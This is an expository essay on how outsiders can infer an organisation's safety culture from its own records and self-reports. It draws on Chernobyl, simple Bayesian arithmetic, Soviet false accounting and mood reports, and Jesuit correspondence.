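# Inferring the internal culture of closed organisations from their own reports and records

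## What is being inferred, and from what

People who study an organisation from outside often have to work out how its members think and behave from the documents those members produce. Historians do this with the files of secret services, and accident investigators with the logs of power plants and airlines. Regulators and researchers must now do the same with companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), which publish long accounts of their own safety work. They all want to infer the organisation's culture, meaning the assumptions, values and habits that its members share and act on, whether or not anyone has written them down.

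In a common form of the problem, a company examines its own handling of safety, finds nothing seriously wrong and sends its self-assessment to an outsider. The company may have reached that result because its staff are careful. But a careless company might well send much the same document, because its managers want to look careful or believe they are. The outsider has to decide how far, if at all, the document should change their opinion of the company.

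### Three levels of culture

The organisational psychologist Schein (2010), in *Organizational Culture and Leadership*, sorts culture into three levels by how easily an observer can see them. Artefacts are the most visible level and include everything a newcomer would see or hear, such as office layout, organisation charts, routines and published lists of values. Stated values are the next level, made up of the beliefs and rules by which members explain the organisation to themselves and others. Basic assumptions are the deepest level, and members take them so much for granted that they find behaviour based on any other premise inconceivable.

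Schein illustrates how a value reaches the deepest level of a culture with the example of a manager who proposes more advertising when sales are falling. At first her colleagues treat this as only her opinion. If they act on it and sales recover, they come to share her belief, and if advertising keeps working, they forget that anyone doubted it. By then the belief shapes decisions without anyone needing to state it, so memos and minutes are unlikely to contain it.

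Records give an outsider direct access to artefacts. In *Coming to a New Awareness of Organizational Culture* (MIT Sloan Management Review), Schein classes public documents such as charters as artefacts and warns that they are easy to obtain but hard to interpret. An observer can describe how a group behaves and still not understand why. Policies and mission statements also contain stated values. Assumptions must be inferred, and Schein thinks it especially dangerous to infer them from artefacts alone, because readers project their own experience onto what they see. Someone who associates informality with idleness, for example, will judge a relaxed office inefficient.

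Stated values can mislead too. Schein recounts that Hewlett-Packard promoted consensus and teamwork as "The HP Way", while engineers in its computer division found that they had to be competitive and political to get ahead. Such a gap is useful to an outsider. The website *Nuclear Safety Culture* quotes Schein's advice to look for conflicts between an organisation's policies and what its people do, and then to identify what drives the behaviour.

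Suppose a power plant's policy puts safety above the production schedule, but its maintenance logs show that crews postponed repairs before every output deadline. Together, the policy and the logs suggest that people at the plant assume meeting deadlines comes before safety, though nobody there would write this down. An investigator would still have to rule out more ordinary explanations, such as a shortage of spare parts.

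### Safety culture and safety climate

The power plant example concerns safety culture, the part of organisational culture that determines how much weight safety gets when it conflicts with speed, cost or output. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term in a summary report on the Chernobyl reactor accident of April 1986. The panel defined it fully in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which establish that, as an overriding priority, nuclear safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance".

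The panel accepted that attitudes are intangible but argued that they lead to tangible signs, which assessors should use to test the underlying attitudes. It also predicted that everyone who works on nuclear safety would respond to its description of a good culture by saying, "But this is what we do already". It therefore added detailed questions for organisations to ask themselves, intended as an aid to self-examination rather than a checklist.

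The number of definitions of safety culture has since grown to more than 51, according to Ellis, Falkland and colleagues (2023) in *Issues and complexities in safety culture assessment in healthcare*. Many of them involve a conflict between goals. Key, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Culture Assessment and Continuous Improvement in Aviation*, describe a tug-of-war between safety and goals such as production and profit, and hold that how an organisation resolves it defines the strength of its safety culture. The most informative records are therefore those of decisions in which choosing safety meant giving up some of another goal, since an organisation's choice of a safe option that was also cheap is little evidence of its priorities.

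Safety climate is a narrower idea. It refers to what staff say about safety at one moment, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. The psychologist Zohar introduced the measure in 1980 with a 40-item questionnaire that he gave to workers in 20 industrial organisations. Key and colleagues report that the workers' answers agreed with one another and correlated with the ratings of experienced safety inspectors.

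Griffin and Curcuruto (2016), in *Safety Climate in Organizations*, write that employees can consciously evaluate the perceptions that make up climate, whereas the assumptions behind a culture are more implicit. Key and colleagues repeat a comparison of culture to personality and climate to mood. Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2018) also distinguish the two by their usual methods, associating culture with observation and interviews, and climate with questionnaires.

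Many writers use "culture" and "climate" interchangeably, which causes trouble when the evidence is a survey. *The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire*, a paper on a survey of hospital staff, calls its results climate because surveys generally cannot measure behaviour, values or competencies. A favourable score is thus a record of climate. Inferring culture from that score is a further step, and its soundness depends on what the survey measures.

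### Closed organisations and their records

Outsiders cannot freely observe a closed organisation, so they depend on what it or its members release. Monahan and Fisher point out in *Strategies for Obtaining Access to Secretive or Guarded Organizations* (2014) that many such organisations profoundly influence people's access to basic needs while remaining almost invisible to the public. They add that members of a guarded organisation may have valid reasons to avoid scrutiny even when they are doing nothing wrong.

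Organisations also vary in how closed they are. In *Secrecy at Work*, Costas and Grey find secrecy in every workplace, whether people are protecting knowledge from competitors or sharing confidential gossip. Security agencies are among the most closed organisations. In *Navigating secrecy in security research*, Bosma, de Goede and Pallister-Wilkins (2020) describe classification and obfuscation as the norm there.

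The records of a closed organisation are easiest to sort by the reader that the person or unit writing each record had in mind.

- **Working traces** are messages, logs and notes that people write for colleagues, or for themselves, in order to get a job done. Their writers have little reason to impress an outsider. They also leave out whatever their colleagues already know, which makes the traces hard to follow.
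- **Reports to superiors** include progress reports and most incident reports. The reader often has power over the writer's pay, promotion or budget.
- **Self-assessments** are an organisation's judgements of itself, such as internal reviews and staff surveys. Managers commission them and sometimes have to show them to a regulator.
- **Documents for outsiders** include annual reports, submissions to regulators and the system cards in which AI developers describe a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. Their writers know that critics, customers and courts may read them.

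A record can reach readers it was not written for. In late 2019, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 Max 8, the US Federal Aviation Administration surveyed the roughly 7,000 staff of its aviation safety office about safety culture. The agency did not publish the results, but excerpts leaked to the press in 2020. Nearly half of the respondents disagreed that the agency bases its safety decisions on data regardless of outside pressure. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2022), written to advise the agency on this subject, relied on newspaper accounts of the survey because its expert committee had not seen the survey itself. The committee therefore knew only those parts of the agency's self-assessment that someone had chosen to leak and journalists had chosen to print.

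### From event to evidence

Selection begins well before an organisation releases any documents. A series of steps connects an event inside the organisation to the conclusion an outsider draws from it, and information can be lost at each step.

| Step | How information can be lost |
|---|---|
| An event happens | Some dangerous habits go on for years without causing any event |
| Someone notices it | Staff miss it, or regard it as normal |
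| Someone writes it down | The writer lacks time, fears blame or leaves out the cause |
| Someone passes it up | Managers soften it or hold it back |
| The organisation keeps it | Staff delete, misfile or discard it |
| Someone releases it | Lawyers, censors or leakers choose what outsiders get |
| An outsider reads it | The reader lacks the context, or sees what they expected to see |

The first international account of Chernobyl shows several of these losses. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet experts attributed the accident to an improbable series of rule violations by the operating staff. The advisory panel found this plausible, did not try to develop rival scenarios, and based its first report on it. In the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), the panel revised its view based on two later Soviet reports and other new analysis.

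The 1986 presentation had left out a defect in the reactor's shutdown rods. As a rod began to fall from its fully withdrawn position, it pushed water out of the bottom of the core, which momentarily increased the nuclear reaction there. An emergency shutdown could therefore raise the reactor's power. The effect was discovered at another Soviet plant, Ignalina, in 1983. The chief engineering organisation then told every plant with reactors of this type that it intended to restrict the full withdrawal of rods, but it never did so, and the matter was apparently forgotten. Chernobyl's operators also did not know the causes of a related accident at Leningrad in 1975.

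People had noticed the hazard and written about it. The failures came later, when nobody acted on the warning and the experts in Vienna left out the defect. At least one of the alleged violations was also imaginary, because no rule at the time prohibited running the reactor continuously below 700 megawatts.

In 1992 the panel still judged the operators' actions harshly. Its biggest change was to conclude that the poor safety culture extended to the designers and regulators of the whole Soviet nuclear industry, whereas a reader of the 1986 account would have looked for it mainly in the control room. The missing information had made the first conclusion uncertain and had also directed attention to the wrong people.

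### How far a record should change an opinion

Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, gives a way to calculate how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. In its simplest form the rule reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

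In an example with invented numbers, 300 of 1,000 organisations have a poor safety culture and the other 700 have a healthy one. Before reading anything, an outsider should put the chance that a given organisation has a poor culture at 30%. If 90% of the healthy organisations and 80% of the poor ones produce a clean self-report, there will be 630 clean reports from healthy organisations and 240 from poor ones. About 28% of the organisations with a clean report (240 of 870) therefore have a poor culture, so a clean report should lower the outsider's estimate by only about two percentage points.

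A damaging internal admission can be strong evidence of a poor culture. Suppose 700 organisations have a healthy culture and 300 a poor one, and such an admission turns up in 2% of the healthy ones and 20% of the poor ones. That makes 14 healthy organisations and 60 poor ones, so an organisation with such an admission has a 60 in 74 chance, or about 81%, of having a poor culture.

| Evidence | Healthy organisations | Poor organisations | Likelihood ratio | Chance of poor culture afterwards |
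|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean self-report | 90% | 80% | 0.89 | 28% |
| No clean self-report | 10% | 20% | 2 | 46% |
| Damaging admission | 2% | 20% | 10 | 81% |
| No damaging admission | 98% | 80% | 0.82 | 26% |

A clean report is weak evidence because nearly every organisation produces one. For the same reason, an organisation's failure to produce one deserves more attention than the report would have. The admission is strong evidence because healthy organisations seldom write one, even if it is also uncommon among poor organisations. In the example, four out of five poor organisations never write an admission, so an outsider who searches the files and finds none has learned little.

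The result also depends on the starting point. An outsider who began at 10% instead of 30% would end at about 53% after reading the same admission.

How much each additional clean report adds depends on how independent it is of the others. Ten independent clean reports would together lower the chance of a poor culture from 30% to about 12%. Ten annual reports from the same office, written to the same template, are far from independent, and the tenth may add almost nothing to the first.

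Statements against the writer's interest carry special weight because people seldom make them when they are untrue. A manager who writes that her own department skipped its safety tests, for example, risks her reputation and perhaps her job.

However, the writer's own interest matters more, and it may differ from the organisation's. A memo that embarrasses the company can serve its author if he is fighting a rival department, or if he runs the safety team and wants a larger budget. Suppose such quarrels are common enough that damaging memos turn up in 15% of organisations with a healthy culture and 20% of those with a poor one. The likelihood ratio then falls from 10 to about 1.3, and finding a damaging memo raises the chance of a poor culture only to about 36%. A healthy organisation that encourages its staff to record their own mistakes will also produce more admissions, which weakens the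 inference further.

In one of the two later Soviet reports on Chernobyl, a commission reporting to the state committee that supervised nuclear safety described at length how ineffective Soviet nuclear regulation had been before the accident. The report is hard to classify because this looks like an admission against interest but could equally have served as an argument for giving the supervisors more power. The commission's technical findings are less of a problem, because engineers elsewhere could check the effect of the shutdown rods without trusting anyone's motives.

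## How reports change on their way up an organisation

Several people have usually handled a report before it reaches the head of an organisation. Even if they were all honest, the report may mislead, because their small choices about wording and relevance tend to skew it in the same direction.

Suppose a technician at a power plant tests twenty emergency valves and finds that two of them stick before they open. He postponed their last service, so he has a stake in what he writes. He notes "slight stiffness" and leaves out the service date. His supervisor knows that the plant manager wants to restart the reactor on Friday, so she adds that nothing in the test prevents a restart, which is true under the rules. The form she fills in has only two boxes, "operational" and "not operational". A valve that opens late counts as operational, so she has nowhere to record the stiffness.

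The plant's weekly report then lists all twenty valves as operational. The company's monthly report, which covers nine plants in two pages, states that all emergency systems are available. Nobody has written anything false, but the technician hears nothing back and stops mentioning stiff valves. From then on the files no longer record the fault, and a later reader cannot tell whether the valves were well maintained or the technician had stopped reporting problems.

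A better form would have kept the stiffness on record, but it would not have changed what the supervisor thought her manager wanted to hear. When a writer has a lot at stake and the reader wants one particular number, the writer may invent facts, not just slant them.

### False accounting by Soviet managers

Soviet factories and farms worked to production quotas, called plans, which had the force of law. A factory director whose monthly output fell one percentage point short lost a bonus usually worth 20% to 50% of basic salary. Managers made up shortfalls by adding fictional goods, known in Russian as *pripiski*, to their reports.

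Harrison (2010), in *Forging Success*, used Soviet archives to study fraudulent reporting from 1943 to 1962. His sources were summaries of 59 trials that followed a secret government decree of 1946, and 88 cases considered proven by the Communist Party's control commission, which investigated misconduct by party members. Earlier researchers had relied mainly on a censored press and on interviews with emigrants, who described small deceptions as common and large ones as rare. In the cases that give a figure, the average fraud covered 25% of the plan in the trials and 22% in the party investigations. Petty frauds seldom reached a court or Moscow, so these averages do not prove the emigrants wrong. Harrison infers that many small frauds went unrecorded.

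Some managers counted the following month's output towards the current month's plan. On 31 August 1943 a tank factory in Cheliabinsk reported that it had fulfilled its August plan, but it did not do so until 15 September. By the end of September it was 44% short of that month's plan. The provincial party secretary knew this and told the director to make up the difference by 5 October. On 2 October the factory reported 100.3% fulfilment to Moscow, although it did not finish the work until 15 October.

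Other managers delivered goods that were unfinished or unfit for use. In the last days of 1960, city leaders in Cheliabinsk accepted as complete 36 blocks of flats that had no floors, plaster or heating and, in some cases, no roof.

Most of these schemes needed accomplices, because a customer who was counting on a delivery would notice if it didn't come. In November 1960 local leaders in the Ovruch district of Ukraine gave farms receipts for 2,000 tons of potatoes that the farms were supposed to store until spring. The state purchasing office paid the farms 340 rubles a ton, and they agreed to pay back 700 rubles a ton if they failed to deliver. By spring the potatoes were gone, and the farms paid. The farms could now show that they had sold the potatoes, and the office that it had bought and resold them.

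An auditor who compared the buyer's books with the seller's would have found that they agreed, but the records were not independent, because both parties had the same reason to lie.

People outside the arrangement often exposed it. Workers at the tank factory began to grumble when it won third prize in a national competition, and their complaints probably ended the deception. Residents of the unfinished flats protested. Whistleblowers inside an organisation ran a greater risk, because they often complained about their immediate superiors, who could retaliate long before Moscow replied. Harrison (2009), in an earlier version of *Forging Success*, suggests that newcomers may have been more willing to speak, because keeping quiet would have meant accepting responsibility for old frauds that were unlikely to benefit them.

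Penalties depended heavily on timing. During the crackdown of 1946 and 1947, the courts convicted 242 of 249 defendants in four months, sent most of them to prison and sentenced four to death. Each additional accomplice was associated with about five more months in the average sentence. In ordinary times the party was lenient. Four out of five party cases ended in a transfer to another post or a milder penalty, and Harrison found no link between the penalty and the size of the fraud.

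The leniency makes sense if superiors also gained from false reports. A provincial party secretary won credit when the factories and farms under him met their plans, so he had little reason to expose a shortfall. He also could not easily tell whether a manager had broken the rules out of greed or to get the job done. For leaders at the top, admitting that a plan had failed could mean admitting that it had been impossible. This explanation remains an interpretation, because the party's files record penalties more reliably than motives.

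In the 16 party cases that record a manager's false claim, the lowest was 100% of the plan and the median was 100.9%. Managers avoided claiming much more because planners would have raised the next quota. A factory that met its plan and one that missed it would both report about 100%, so the report has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Moscow could learn little about production from such a report, though a historian can use it to find out exactly what Moscow demanded.

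The same wish to please affected reports to the national leadership. In December 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, launched a campaign to match American meat consumption by 1965. The party chief of Riazan province promised enormous increases, and Khrushchev publicly endorsed the promises. Reported deliveries rose sharply, partly because officials counted the same meat more than once as it moved between provinces. The scandal broke in January 1961. Later that year the control commission, whose job was to tell the leadership the truth about party members, admitted that it had not passed on warnings about false accounting in agriculture to the Central Committee.

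### The two-part letters of the Jesuits

A Soviet manager had to report his results in a single figure, which served as both information and proof of his success. The Jesuits, a Catholic order, tried to keep these two uses apart. Their head, the superior general, governed a worldwide membership from Rome, largely by post. Juan de Polanco, an early secretary of the order, wrote that without constant information its leaders would be "in the dark like the blind" (quoted in Friedrich 2009, *Governance in the Society of Jesus 1540-1773*).

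Outsiders also wanted to read the Jesuits' letters. Ignatius of Loyola, the first superior general, once needed to show two letters to a pair of cardinals and had trouble covering up the parts he didn't want them to see. In *Ignatius on Writing*, a letter of 10 December 1542, he told members to divide their reports. The main letter, fit to show anybody, was to describe their preaching, hearing of confessions and other spiritual work in a way that would strengthen readers' faith. Illness, business, news and anything unedifying belonged on separate sheets.

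He asked members to draft, correct and recopy the main letter, but they could write the sheets in haste. The sheets were for anything he would not want to show a cardinal, though he did not call them confidential.

Ignatius also edited members' letters before he circulated copies, picking out the edifying parts, rearranging the wording and cutting the rest. A historian who has only a circulated copy therefore reads only what Ignatius chose to keep.

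The main letters are good evidence of how the order wished to appear and which activities it valued, but weaker evidence of how well those activities went. Writing them may also have changed what members did. *Spiritual Edification and Publishing Policies in Jesuit Work in South American Missions* (Dejo, 2021) describes the writing rules that Polanco drew up in 1547, and the hope that having to write would make members "wake up and do something that can be written". If it did, a rise in reported sermons could reflect a real increase in preaching, perhaps with less time spent on work that made duller letters.

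Friedrich found the Jesuit order's yearly reports full of exact counts of confessions, conversions and sermons, though he doubts that anyone used the tables to set policy. One Jesuit called producing them "a donkey's job". Rome placed the local reports one after another, with hardly any attempt at synthesis. This kept details that a summary would have lost, but it left Rome without an overall picture of the order.

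A historian can learn about money, sickness and daily difficulties from the separate sheets. The sheets too have limits, because Jesuits rarely wrote down the spiritual reflection behind their administrative decisions.

Comparing the two parts can reveal more than either does alone. Imagine a missionary whose main letter reports 200 baptisms, while his separate sheet mentions that most of the converts have stopped coming to church. A historian who reads both can tell that he knew of the problem, was willing to tell Rome, and thought outsiders should not hear of it. This reasoning works only for matters that would otherwise have belonged in the main letter. Ignatius also sent dull business to the sheets, so a topic's absence from the main letter does not show that it was embarrassing.

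The leaders in Rome wanted the unpolished facts for themselves. Minutes of the general's meetings with his advisers show that they read the incoming letters, delayed decisions when they had too little information and reprimanded the official responsible. *Lifting the lid on the Jesuits* (Holman, 2026), a review of a book on the order in Renaissance Italy, mentions confidential reports marked "soli", for the superior general alone. The general's regional advisers also had their own correspondents, who Friedrich thinks probably supplied extra information. Some local records were franker than the main letters were meant to be. *The Voices of Memoria*, an essay on Jesuit record-keeping, notes that the news in house diaries was not always good or edifying.

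### Why people withhold bad news

People are reluctant to pass on bad news even when they have no bonus or promotion to lose. Rosen and Tesser (1970) tested this in *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information*. Students who had come for an experiment learned of a telephone message asking another participant to call home about either good or bad news. Those who knew the news was bad were less likely to pass on the whole message, although they had not caused the bad news and did not work for the person it concerned.

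Bond and Anderson (1987), in *The Reluctance to Transmit Bad News*, tested why people hesitate to deliver it. Participants who had to tell someone a test result took longer to report a failure than a success, but only when the other person could see them. This suggests that people hesitate more because they worry about how they will look than because giving bad news distresses them. Both experiments involved brief meetings between strangers, so neither shows how large the effect is between an employee and a manager who decides her pay.

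In *Organizational Silence*, a theoretical paper without new data, Morrison and Milliken (2000) argue that managers who fear criticism, and who believe employees are selfish and management knows best, tend to centralise decisions and give staff few ways to send criticism upwards. Employees compare their experiences and conclude that speaking up is useless or dangerous. Silence then becomes a shared habit, which new employees can pick up without ever being punished for speaking.

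The same researchers and a colleague, Hewlin, later interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003) and found that 85% had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The sample was small and not random, so the percentage is weak evidence about workplaces in general, but the interviews revealed silence that company files would miss.

Employees may also say they support a policy they dislike, rather than just stay silent. The economist Kuran calls this preference falsification, misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), on the East European revolutions of 1989, he uses an imaginary group of ten people to explain how it can hide discontent. Each person will openly oppose the government once a certain share of the group already does. The ten thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and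 100%.

The first person, 10% of the group, protests alone, and nobody follows because the next threshold is 20%. If one of the people with a threshold of 20% becomes slightly braver and will join at 10%, open opposition rises to 20%. That is enough for the next person to join, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting.

Private opinion in the group has barely changed, yet an observer would have seen near-total loyalty one day and near-total revolt the next. If the model holds for companies, unanimous minutes are poor evidence of agreement. The thresholds are hard to measure in advance, so the model explains sudden reversals better than it predicts them.

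### How much bad news reaches the top

Modest losses at each handover add up quickly. Suppose, using invented percentages, that a report passes through four handovers, and at each one people pass on 70% of the bad news and 95% of the good. After the fourth, about 24% of the bad news and 81% of the good would remain.

| Stage | Bad news remaining | Good news remaining |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 items | 100 items |
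| After one handover | 70 | 95 |
| After two | 49 | 90 |
| After three | 34 | 86 |
| After four | 24 | 81 |

If four people in turn each pass on 70% of the bad news they receive, only 24% of it reaches the top (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.24). Bad news made up half of what happened, but it makes up less than a quarter of what the head of the organisation hears. Nobody needs to have behaved outrageously for this to happen, since each person passed on most of what they received.

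The head could correct for the loss if she knew the rate, but the answer depends heavily on it. If people pass on 80% of the bad news at each handover, 41% reaches her, and if they pass on 60%, only 13% does. The 24 items on her desk could therefore stand for about 59 problems or about 185.

The calculation also treats all bad news alike. Suppose instead that 70 out of 100 problems are routine and everyone passes them on, while the first supervisor blocks the 30 embarrassing ones. The first handover still loses 30%, but 70 problems now reach the top. The head hears about more problems than before, but none of the ones that people most wanted to hide.

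A bypass channel, such as a confidential hotline or the Jesuits' "soli" reports, lets information skip the handovers. If a hotline carries 30% of all bad news directly to the top, independently of what the ordinary chain lets through, the share that arrives by at least one route rises from 24% to about 47%. The gain depends on how much the two routes overlap, ranging from six percentage points if the hotline repeats everything the chain delivers to 30 points if callers report only what the chain has blocked.

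The head can also use the hotline to check the chain. If about seven of the 30 problems reported to the hotline also came up through the managers, she can estimate that the chain carries roughly a quarter of the bad news, again provided the two routes are unrelated. But a bypass can also start to filter reports, as the Soviet control commission did. If the office that runs the hotline passes on only 70% of what it hears, the share of bad news that reaches the head falls from 47% to 40%.

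A unit whose budget or prestige depends on finding trouble can instead overstate it. Suppose an inspection office uncovers 30% of real problems and adds 20 exaggerated or imaginary ones to justify its existence. It will send up 50 reports in an organisation with 100 real problems and 23 in one with only 10, so ten times as many problems produce only about twice as many reports. Historians face this difficulty with Soviet reports on the popular mood, since the officials who wrote them could have their own reasons for finding discontent.

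## How historians correct for the reporter

Throughout the Soviet period, police and party officials compiled secret summaries, known as *svodki*, of what ordinary people were saying about the government. When the archives opened to foreign scholars after 1991, many hoped the summaries would show what Soviet citizens had thought of their rulers. Others had doubts, because the officials chose what to record and had careers to protect. Their dispute has produced methods that suit any record in which one group of people reports on another.

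### Who wrote the svodki, and for whom

The practice is older than the Soviet state. In October 1915, the tsar's interior minister ordered provincial officials to report every month on the population's "mood" and sent them standard questions. Holquist (1997), in *Information Is the Alpha and Omega of Our Work*, writes that they first called the mood satisfactory and then reported no change every month until the revolution of February 1917.

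The army was more thorough, and its postal censors opened soldiers' letters and sorted them by attitude. In one summary from 1916, they classed 30.25% of the letters as patriotic, 2.15% as depressed and 67.6% as indifferent. The Bolsheviks closed the censorship offices when they took power in 1917, but reopened them in the Red Army a year later because they wanted the information. In 1913 the whole empire employed 49 people to read mail, mainly that of suspected revolutionaries and diplomats. By 1920 the Soviet government employed about 10,000, who read nearly everything that went through the post.

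During the Russian Civil War, the army, the party, the civil administration and the secret police (the Cheka, later the GPU, OGPU and NKVD) all began to compile svodki, or summary reports. They drew on letters, informers' accounts of conversations and remarks made at meetings. Party officials in Leningrad also noted leaflets, graffiti and talk overheard in shops and trains (Rimmel 1999, *Svodki and popular opinion in Stalinist Leningrad*). The officials sometimes used denunciations, but usually identified them as such and commented on how far to trust them.

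A remark went through several hands before it reached a general report. Military censors copied out any passage that revealed the writer's political attitude. Officials then coded the extracts, grouped them by theme and region, and produced a summary twice a month, with a covering letter interpreting it. They fitted people's moods into categories that a Soviet inspection agency had drawn up in 1918. The Cheka's leaders sent faulty reports back with criticisms and told local officers to explain attitudes as well as describe them. A reader of the final report could no longer tell what question had prompted a remark or what else the speaker had said.

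The readers were officials who could act on what they read. Holquist cites an estimate that in the 1920s the police sent other Soviet agencies excerpts from 70% to 90% of the letters they intercepted. In one district party secretary's file, many of the slips have handwritten notes of the measures taken.

### The dispute over what they prove

Rimmel defends the svodki as evidence of real opinion, at least of critical opinion. A worker who attacked Stalin in front of colleagues risked arrest and gained nothing, so he probably meant it. Praise was safe and could help a career. It also repeated the party newspaper's slogans, so a reader cannot tell whether the speaker was sincere, frightened or ambitious. In December 1934, after an assassin killed Sergei Kirov, Leningrad's party leader, a cleaner at a sweet factory in the city said that the women weeping for him just wanted promotion.

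Rimmel's best evidence is a pattern that the officials who compiled the reports had no obvious reason to create. After the murder, a rumour spread that the assassin, Leonid Nikolaev, was a jealous husband. Office staff, party members and students made up 33% of the people in her sample who said something negative, but about 57% of those who repeated this rumour. A surplus of informers in offices could not easily explain the difference, since it would have raised both figures. Harvard interviews with Soviet refugees also found that educated city-dwellers were more likely than workers or peasants to believe rumours over the press. The interviewers and the Leningrad officials shared no motive, so their agreement gives the pattern some support. However, Rimmel accepts that the files cannot show how many people held each opinion.

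Holquist argues that the most important fact about the svodki is that a government wanted such reports at all, and that historians who search them only for public opinion miss this. In his view, officials gathered information on people's attitudes to change those attitudes. One of his examples is a 1919 report by an agent of the Whites, the Bolsheviks' opponents in the civil war. Only 2% to 3% of men in the agent's district had evaded conscription, but he still complained that some of the others had come unwillingly. An official of the old empire would have been satisfied with their obedience, but the agent also wanted them to believe in the cause.

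Historians can infer little about Bolshevism in particular from the existence of mood reports, because governments of very different kinds produced them. Germany's military command asked for reports on civilian mood in March 1916, French prefects were sending them regularly from mid-1917, and the British army began summarising soldiers' letters in early 1918. In May 1918 the anti-Bolshevik government of the Don region in southern Russia set up an information agency, whose agents travelled disguised as actors, refugees and obstetricians. The Soviets began regular mood reports a few months later.

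According to Holquist, the Bolsheviks differed in how their officials used such methods. During the grain collections of 1920–21, for instance, they refused to accept drought as an excuse. They assumed that a farmer who delivered too little was unwilling, and often had him shot.

One reply to Holquist is that a report's purpose does not determine its accuracy. Officials who want to change people's minds have good reason to find out what they think, and Holquist accepts that the svodki contain data on moods. But his argument still makes it harder to take the svodki at face value, because people knew they were being monitored. Soldiers in the First World War avoided the military post, and one added a postscript asking the censor to let his letter through. The Don agents reported that people were afraid to speak openly, so what the agents recorded was partly a response to their own presence.

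Another objection is that the compilers looked for some opinions more than others. Graziosi (1999), in *The new Soviet archival sources*, doubts that anyone can write a satisfying history of ordinary people from police reports, which show them only as suspicious and hostile observers saw them. Rimmel agrees that the police concentrated on dissent, but points out that party officials had reason to report popular support, which reflected well on their work. Their reports of discontent therefore deserve more trust than the police's.

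This argument is good, though weaker than it first looks. As Rimmel mentions in a footnote, party officials also had to prove that they were vigilant. The safest report may have been one with a few complaints, enough to show that the writer was listening but too few to suggest that he was failing. Officials did nearly always describe critical remarks as isolated cases.

The most serious charge is that the police invented conspiracies to justify their jobs and budgets. Some historians have gone further and called Stalin a weak dictator, at the mercy of the people who supplied his facts. Harrison (2016), in *Fact and Fantasy in Soviet Records*, replies that investigators could invent only what their leaders already believed. In 1934, for example, Stalin wrote that an officer who had mutinied was "of course (of course!)" not alone and must be a Polish-German or Japanese agent. Investigators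 learned from such remarks what they were supposed to find. Harrison adds that Stalin kept the police force small and did not let it analyse policy, which gave it little opportunity to manipulate him.

If Harrison is right, the bias is predictable, but that does not make the files more accurate. A confession to spying for Japan is nearly worthless as evidence when investigators would have extracted it from innocent and guilty people alike. His claim that the police had no say in policy may also be too strong. Rimmel found that in 1935 the Leningrad NKVD proposed tighter control over movement in and out of the city, and that a local party decree reused much of the proposal's wording. Police who could get such measures adopted had a motive to select alarming facts, even if they made nothing up. Harrison writes about the files of individual investigations. For the mood reports, he relies on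 the historian Sarah Davies, who he says reached similar conclusions.

### Working rules

Historians can accept much of what every side in this dispute argues, because each has identified a different way a report can mislead. The resulting rules are simple to state but harder to apply.

Historians can start by finding out who asked for the report, what they asked, and what happened to officials whose answers disappointed them. The tsarist governors' reports of "no changes" are poor evidence that the provinces were calm, but better evidence that officials had to send something every month and did not know, or did not care, what the minister wanted.

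Historians compare reporters whose interests conflict. Agreement between a party official and a policeman means more than agreement between two policemen. Agreement means little if both reporters gain from the same story, as Soviet farms and purchasing offices did when they certified each other's reports of potatoes that didn't exist. Reporters' methods can differ as much as their interests. In 1915 the elected council of Kostroma province asked villagers about the war and classed 44% of nearly 600 replies as depressed, twenty times the share in the army's summary of soldiers' letters. Villagers may have been gloomier than soldiers, but soldiers also knew that censors would read their letters.

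Historians separate what a person said from the label the report's compiler gave it. In January 1935 a court sentenced Grigory Zinoviev, a former party leader whom the press had linked to Kirov's murder, to ten years in prison. The newspapers had spent weeks demanding the harshest punishment, and some Leningrad workers complained that he should have been shot. Party officials filed these complaints as "unhealthy", alongside remarks in Zinoviev's favour. A historian who counted all "unhealthy" remarks as opposition to Stalin would have included people who had believed the newspapers.

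Historians look for details the reporter had no reason to invent. Rimmel trusts reports of arguments in which both sides speak. In one, the chairman of a collective farm said that all the leaders should be slaughtered, and a woman replied that the farm gave them seven kilograms of bread for a day's work and that he was an idler. Her reason for supporting the system came from her own life, which makes it more convincing than a slogan. But a talented informer can make up vivid details, so they are not proof.

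Historians test the reports against diaries, letters, refugee interviews or later events. Peter Stoilov, a Leningrad worker whose account is now in an émigré archive in New York, resented the "voluntary" donations that workers had to make, and the same complaint appears many times in the svodki. Outside sources have their own biases, since refugees may need to justify leaving. For evidence of sincere support, Rimmel therefore turns to later dissidents who admitted they had once believed in Stalin, because the admission did them no good.

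Finally, historians treat standard phrases and gaps as data. Kaasik, in *On the Attitudes of Residents of the Estonian SSR*, describes party reports from the decades after Stalin in which officials reduced whatever criticism they had heard to the words "there are also some shortcomings". References to "bourgeois nationalism" became more frequent from the late 1960s, but the party was then running a campaign against it, and officials used the phrase for every kind of disobedience. Historians can therefore use the increase as good evidence of the campaign, but it does little to show that Estonian opinion changed.

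Historians need to be more cautious about gaps in the records. Graziosi criticises those who conclude that something never happened because no document mentions it, when a telephone call at night might have settled the matter. As an experiment, he read the minutes of his own university department and found that, according to them, he and his colleagues had almost always agreed. Rimmel found that many Moscow party files that might have matched her Leningrad ones had been destroyed. She suspects that Nikita Khrushchev, who ran the Moscow party from 1935 to 1938, was responsible, but this remains a hypothesis.

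### A report from Kharkiv, 1929

In January 1929 Stalin decided to exile his defeated rival Leon Trotsky from the Soviet Union, and the police arrested Trotsky's supporters in many cities. The GPU's district office in Kharkiv, then the capital of Soviet Ukraine, compiled a top-secret report on how local workers reacted. The Lviv Center's *Kharkiv workers on the arrests of Soviet oppositionists in 1929* gives the full text in English.

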